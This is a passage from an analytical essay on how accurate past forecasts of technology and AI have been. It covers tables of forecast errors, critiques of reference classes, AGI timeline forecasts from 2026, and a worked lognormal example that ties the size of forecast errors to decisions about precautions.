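| Telephones | AT&T: demand for the Picturephone | Adoption | Not stated | Too high; 453 users at the peak | Little need for video, few people to call |
| Telephones | AT&T: US mobile subscribers in 2000 | Adoption | 20 years | Too low by a factor of 121 | Probably assumed phones would stay heavy and expensive |
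| Energy | Cost of US nuclear power | Price | Various | Too low by a factor of 3 | Construction costs rose |
| Energy | IEA: solar capacity added in 2015 | Adoption | 5 years | Too low by a factor of 10 | Assumed flat yearly additions |
| Human-level AI | Simon: machines can do any work a man can | Capability | 20 years | Too early by 46 years so far | Underestimated the difficulty |
| Human-level AI | Researchers in 2016: 32 nearer milestones | Capability | 5½ years | About right in total | Opposite errors cancelled |
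| AI test scores | Hypermind: best MATH score in June 2022 | Capability | 10 months | Too low by a factor of 4 | Few earlier scores to go on |
| AI test scores | *AI 2027*: best SWE-bench score in August 2025 | Capability | 4 months | Too high, 85% against 75% | Assumed growth would speed up sooner |
| AI in use | Hinton: stop training radiologists | Effect | 5–10 years | Wrong direction so far; hospitals hired more | Reading scans is only part of the job |
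| AI in use | AI Digest readers: AI revenue in 2025 | Adoption | 1 year | Too low by a factor of 1.9 | Probably expected growth to slow |

Nobody drew these forecasts at random, so the share that failed means little. Their causes are more useful.

Some forecasters assumed that conditions at the time would last. Jobs judged subscriptions by the services of 2003, AT&T probably pictured the phones of 1980, and the IEA expected solar panel sales to stay flat. This mistake usually makes a forecast too low, because companies keep improving products that sell.

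Some forecasts overlooked something the product depended on. Music subscriptions needed broad rights and a good portable player, and a Picturephone was useful only if other people had one. Replacing radiologists would require regulators, hospitals and courts to accept a machine's reading. A forecast that overlooks such a requirement will be too high or too early.

Many of the forecasters also had something to sell, but their errors did not all go in one direction. Jobs was too pessimistic about a rival product. Amodei expected AI's share of code to grow faster than it did, and he underestimated his own company's revenue.

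To correct a forecast of AI, we therefore have to work out which mistake it probably contains. Someone who says AI will never do a certain job because today's models fail at it may be assuming those failures are permanent. Someone who expects law firms to stop hiring once a model passes the bar exam has probably overlooked clients, courts and insurers.

The sizes of the errors are harder to compare. The forecast of 12.7 per cent on MATH could have been too low by a factor of at most 7.9, since no score can exceed 100 per cent, while the number of mobile phones had much more room to grow. The forecasters also had different amounts of feedback. The phone industry and the IEA saw new figures every year and still repeated their mistakes, whereas Simon had no measure of progress towards a machine that could do any work a person can do.

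### Widen, shift or ignore

Someone who knows this record could widen the range around an AI forecast, move its date earlier or later, or ignore such forecasts, but each of these responses needs different evidence.

The evidence for widening forecasters' ranges is fairly strong. Outcomes fell outside the ranges given by Hypermind's forecasters, Carlini's readers and the energy specialists more often than their stated confidence implied. Disagreement between experts is a further reason to widen any one expert's range. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half the variation in their panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. If they mean variance, the full spread is about 1.4 times (√2) as wide as a typical expert's own.

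Past errors justify moving a forecast date only if they mostly run in one direction and come from similar forecasts that someone chose without knowing how they turned out. If errors were equally likely to go either way, six independent forecasts would all miss on the same side only 3 per cent of the time. Forecasts of AI haven't consistently missed on one side over the long run. Dates forecast in the 1960s were too early, most forecasts of test scores since 2021 were too low, and Levermore found that moving researchers' 2016 forecasts earlier or later made them worse.

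The best case for a shift uses only recent forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with several groups' forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were somewhat closer, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94 per cent by September.

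But these misses are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and his own forecasts often fell halfway between the fast and slow trends. Progress stayed on the fast trend, so many forecasts were too low for the same reason. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment. His evidence therefore supports raising short-range forecasts of capability and revenue, but it gives little reason to change forecasts of AI's economic effects or of dates decades away.

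We would need evidence that forecasts do no better than a simple alternative before ignoring them altogether. People who ignore a forecast usually assume that things will stay the same, which is also a forecast. In 1980, that assumption would have underestimated the future number of American mobile subscribers by a factor of about 900. AT&T's forecast, one of the worst in the table, was still more than seven times closer. Extending the trend is a better alternative, and it did about as well as people in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. That is a reason to use the trend rule, which for AI has mostly predicted faster progress than people did.

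### Reasons to discount forecasts of AI

The early hype about AI is one reason to discount forecasts of it, but that hype was a single episode that ended in the 1970s, and today's forecasters have decades of data that Simon lacked.

A better reason for doubt is that much of the evidence comes from interested parties. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that most details about the technology and its risks have come from AI companies. Even METR investigated Anthropic from outside at the company's invitation, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish,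 a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would have helped others go faster.

A forecaster's stake in the answer is a reason to discount the forecast, and we can sometimes estimate by how much. Todd found that readers would have done well to assume that what company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18. This rough rule comes from a period of fast progress and concerns claims about the next few months, so it doesn't follow that what a leader expects in seven years will take seven to 21.

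Long lead times create a different problem, because someone who forecasts an event for 2050 gets no correction for decades. As a partial remedy, the AI Futures Project periodically estimates how fast real events are moving compared with its *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2026 it put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. It calculated that at 75 per cent, AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers in mid-2027.

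This gives feedback within months, but the result depends on which predictions are included. The August estimate left out some older ones, including benchmark predictions for mid-2025. Among these was probably the SWE-bench prediction, which had been too high. The project disclosed the omission, and adding those predictions back might lower the estimated pace.

### Matthews's reply

In April 2026 the writer Dylan Matthews argued in *The AI people have been right a lot* that people who doubted AI forecasters should learn from their own record. He recalls attending a 2015 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. Surprised by how many people there worried about advanced AI, he wrote an article warning that they were neglecting the world's poor for a technology that did not exist. He now says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

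Matthews had reasoned that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He has since concluded that these groups are worse at prediction than he thought, or have less reason to try. He had also distrusted any argument that required many imaginative leaps. As evidence that the AI forecasters deserve more trust, he cites the predictions for 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024. He calls them very accurate, except that they put revenue far too low. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews expected the total to be $650–700 billion, which would give a level error (forecast divided by outcome) of 0.74 to 0.80.

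Matthews's examples have a selection problem. He remembers Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of its model Claude, partly because they later became important. People who made confident predictions in 2015 and were wrong are easier to forget. Matthews does mention the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose predictions went badly, and he calls his new trust a blunt heuristic. He also isn't a neutral judge, because he works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, where Cotra built her model of AI timelines. A fairer test would grade everything that people at the conference had written about AI by 2015, whether or not they later became important.

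Most of the successes he cites also had lead times of one or two years. Cotra's long-range record is less impressive, since her 2020 model gave a median date in the early 2050s. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), she wrote that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If anything like that happens, her 2020 median was far too late.

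The sceptics' examples are selected too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and only one of the five it has settled came true. The four failures include Hinton's claim about radiologists and Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so this hit rate is weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

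Matthews's practical advice holds despite these objections because it requires very little. In 2015 he would have dismissed a prediction of 30 per cent economic growth a year, whereas now he is extremely sceptical. Suppose this means raising a probability from 1 to 20 per cent. If the event happens, his Brier score improves from 0.98 to 0.64. If it doesn't, the score worsens from almost 0 to 0.04. The change improves his expected score if such predictions come true more than about one time in ten. Nobody has shown that they come true that often, but after the past five years it would be hard to be confident that the rate is lower.

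### Which past cases to count

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer places expectations of an AI rupture in a much older reference class, the many predictions that the world is about to end or be transformed. He expects believers to reply that they are smarter than earlier prophets, and answers that the earlier prophets believed the same about themselves.

This is a fair warning about the appeal of such beliefs, but most of the beliefs in his class weren't based on measurements. Someone who predicts a religious apocalypse can't regularly check whether it is on schedule. Luu applies a more modest rule, that if something is already happening, people who call it impossible are probably wrong. This rule is a reason to doubt that AI can't speed up research at all, but we can't use it to predict how far the speed-up will go.

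Adjusting a forecast for past error gives very different results depending on which past forecasts are used as the reference class. Simon and Newell expected a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took 39, which is 3.9 times as long. Hypermind's forecasters expected a score of about 50 per cent on MATH in 46 months, and it took ten months, which is 4.6 times as fast. If a forecast puts human-level AI seven years away, adjusting it by the chess error gives 27 years, and adjusting it by the MATH error gives 18 months.

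Neither case is a good match for a long-range forecast of AI. The chess forecast had a suitable lead time but came from a field with almost no data, and the MATH forecast had data but concerned a single test. The studies that graded many forecasts don't show which reference class to use either, since their hit rates for lead times over ten years run from 14 to 76 per cent. A sensible reader would give some weight to several classes, which mostly widens the range.

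### Forecasts that affect the outcome

A forecast of AI, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can affect what it predicts. Hinton's prediction may have made radiologists scarcer by discouraging students from entering the field. Some of the people who in 2015 expected powerful AI helped to build it, as Olah did at Anthropic, so their success is evidence partly of influence and partly of foresight. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj's reply to Matthews, is subtitled "When the prophecy is wrong-making".

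A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If a forecast of dangerous AI in 2027 persuades governments to slow development, the AI will not arrive that year, and critics may call the forecast wrong. The AI Futures Project now avoids this problem by forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. It made this condition explicit only in August 2026, after noticing that its documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its authors had assumed none.

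Making a forecast conditional on nobody slowing AI development makes it clearer but harder to use and to grade. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50 per cent chance on that condition, and we think there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. Our own probability should then be 35 per cent (0.7 × 0.5). If the slowdown happens, the condition will not have been met, and we will never find out whether 50 per cent was reasonable.

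AI systems may eventually help with such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and nobody has shown that the newer systems have caught up.

### Dates given in late 2026

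Forecasters gave very different dates for advanced AI in 2026, partly because they were forecasting different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (April–May) | AGI | 2050 (2039–2065) | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (April–May) | AGI | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus (October) | General AI | November 2030 (March 2028–October 2036) | None |
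| Metaculus (October) | Weakly general AI | September 2027 (September 2026–November 2029) | None |
| AI Futures Project (November) | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (November) | AI that beats top experts | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

(Single dates are medians, and the ranges in brackets cover the middle half of the probability.)

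The Forecasting Research Institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived once most of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

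The median forecast of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying the forecast's probabilities by that figure gives a chance of AGI of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions.

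The Metaculus question requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires no physical skill, yet Metaculus forecasters expect the event about twenty years sooner than the Institute's panel does. The difference in definition can't easily explain that gap. The panel answered in the spring, before some of the year's fastest progress, and people who choose to answer questions about AI on Metaculus may be more optimistic than an invited panel.

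The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the best human researchers without it. The second is AI that can automate all white-collar work. The project gives the second at least a 35 per cent chance before 2028, while the institute's experts imply about 20 per cent by 2039 for a broadly similar event. The condition about slowdowns explains some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if a slowdown were very likely.

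These dates also move a lot. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025. A copy on Longterm Wiki shows April 2033 a year later, and by October 2026 the median on Metaculus was back to 2030. On the easier question about weakly general AI, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a 2023 forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. That date has passed, and the median is now September 2027. If that is right, the community's forecast was more than twenty years too late in 2020 and nearly two years too early in 2023.

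The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before then. The project reversed that judgement in November 2026, after METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR had found progress about 1.9 times as fast as before and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the increase, which makes the speed-up from AI about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then at less than 4 per cent. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

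The project supports the new date with several calculations, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But much of their input comes from one company, and some of it from employees' estimates of their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too high. In August Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because three methods gave him similar dates for automated coding, though he had chosen the inputs to all three himself. Three months later the evidence surprised all the project's authors. Other readers of METR's report changed their forecasts less. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a superhuman researcher in 2027 a less than 50 per cent chance and worries that some people are overreacting.

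*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of forecasts by different groups of experts, concludes that no group's forecasts seem especially reliable, so they neither rule AGI in nor rule it out in the near future. This is a reason to give a wide range of dates, but not to treat every date as equally likely or to prefer later ones.

### A worked adjustment

A made-up forecast shows how much each correction matters. Suppose the median wait for human-level AI is seven years. Suppose also that the wait is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that one standard deviation is a factor of 2. The wait then has about a 68 per cent chance of being between 3.5 and 14 years.

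To find the chance of arrival within five years, we first work out how many standard deviations five years is from the median:

z = ln(5 ÷ 7) ÷ ln(2) = −0.336 ÷ 0.693 = −0.49

A table of the normal distribution gives a probability of 31 per cent for values below −0.49.

Now suppose the record shows that such forecasts run early by a factor of 1.5, so the wait is usually 1.5 times as long as predicted. The corrected median is 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 years:

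z = ln(5 ÷ 10.5) ÷ ln(2) = −0.742 ÷ 0.693 = −1.07

This gives 14 per cent. If forecasts instead run late by the same factor, the corrected median is 7 ÷ 1.5 = 4.67 years:

z = ln(5 ÷ 4.67) ÷ ln(2) = 0.069 ÷ 0.693 = 0.10

This gives 54 per cent. In the last row of the next table, the median stays at seven years but the factor for one standard deviation doubles from 2 to 4.

| Assumption | Median wait | Within 5 years | More than 20 years |
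|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast as given | 7 years | 31% | 6% |
| Such forecasts run early | 10.5 years | 14% | 18% |
| Such forecasts run late | 4.67 years | 54% | 2% |
| Such forecasts are too narrow | 7 years | 40% | 22% |

As the last row shows, widening a forecast's range while keeping its median raises the chance of a short wait as well as a very long one. So forecasters' overconfidence doesn't by itself imply that AI is further away than they say, though people often argue that it does. A sceptic who wants to lower the five-year figure needs evidence that the whole forecast should shift later.

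A reader who thinks a shift is likely but can't tell which way might give each direction an even chance. The average is then (14 + 54) ÷ 2 = 34 per cent, almost the same as the original 31. Knowing that past errors were large, but not which way the next one will go, hardly changes the estimate.

A factor of 2 is also modest compared with real forecasts. Fitting the same kind of curve to the ranges above gives a factor of about 2.3 for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and about 4 for Metaculus.

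Forecasters who widen their range to allow for the unknown can easily shift its median without noticing. In August 2026 Halstead and Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, adjusted their model's output for "unknown unknowns". Halstead cut the chance of automated coding by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80. A wider range alone would lower the chances at dates after the median, but he also said that unknown factors should move the median later. Lifland moved his dates later for the same reason. He had done this once before, and by August thought that adjustment had been right. The surprise in November, however, pointed towards earlier dates.

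### When a wide range is enough to decide

Suppose we have to decide now whether to take a precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L if human-level AI arrives within five years. It is worth taking if the probability of arrival in that time is greater than C ÷ L.

If the precaution costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 5 per cent. Every probability in the table is above that, so there is no need to know which is right. If the precaution costs 70, it isn't worth taking at any of them. But if it costs 30, it is worth taking at 31, 40 or 54 per cent and not at 14, so the decision depends on which probability is right.

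In that last case a better forecast would be valuable. Suppose forecasts are equally likely to run early or late. If we take the precaution without knowing which, we gain 34 − 30 = 4 on average. If we could find out first, we would take it only when forecasts run late, and gain 54 − 30 = 24 half the time, or 12 on average. Knowing is worth the difference, 12 − 4 = 8, which is more than the cheap precaution costs.

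Measures that take little effort and help at any date, such as requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents, are easy to justify even when the forecast range is wide. Zvi similarly rejects any plan that needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and any plan that assumes 2027 and has no fallback if AI takes longer.

Expensive measures are harder to decide on. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or slow down because they expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 and think companies will not be able to make it safe by then. Zvi gives that date less than an even chance but still thinks the world needs more time. According to The Indian Express, Amodei called for a slowdown, and President Trump and the head of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed with him. A more accurate forecast would settle that dispute only if the two sides agreed about how dangerous the technology is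 and what a slowdown would cost.

A wide range is least helpful to someone who must commit for years and can lose by guessing wrong in either direction. An American who starts medical school in 2026 to become a radiologist will finish training in about 2035. In the worked example, the chance that human-level AI arrives within those nine years is 64 per cent, but it falls to 41 per cent if such forecasts tend to be too early and rises to 83 per cent if they tend to be too late. Even with a precise figure, she would not know whether hospitals would then need fewer radiologists. But she doesn't have to choose a speciality until late in her training, and by then she will know how several years of these forecasts turned out.
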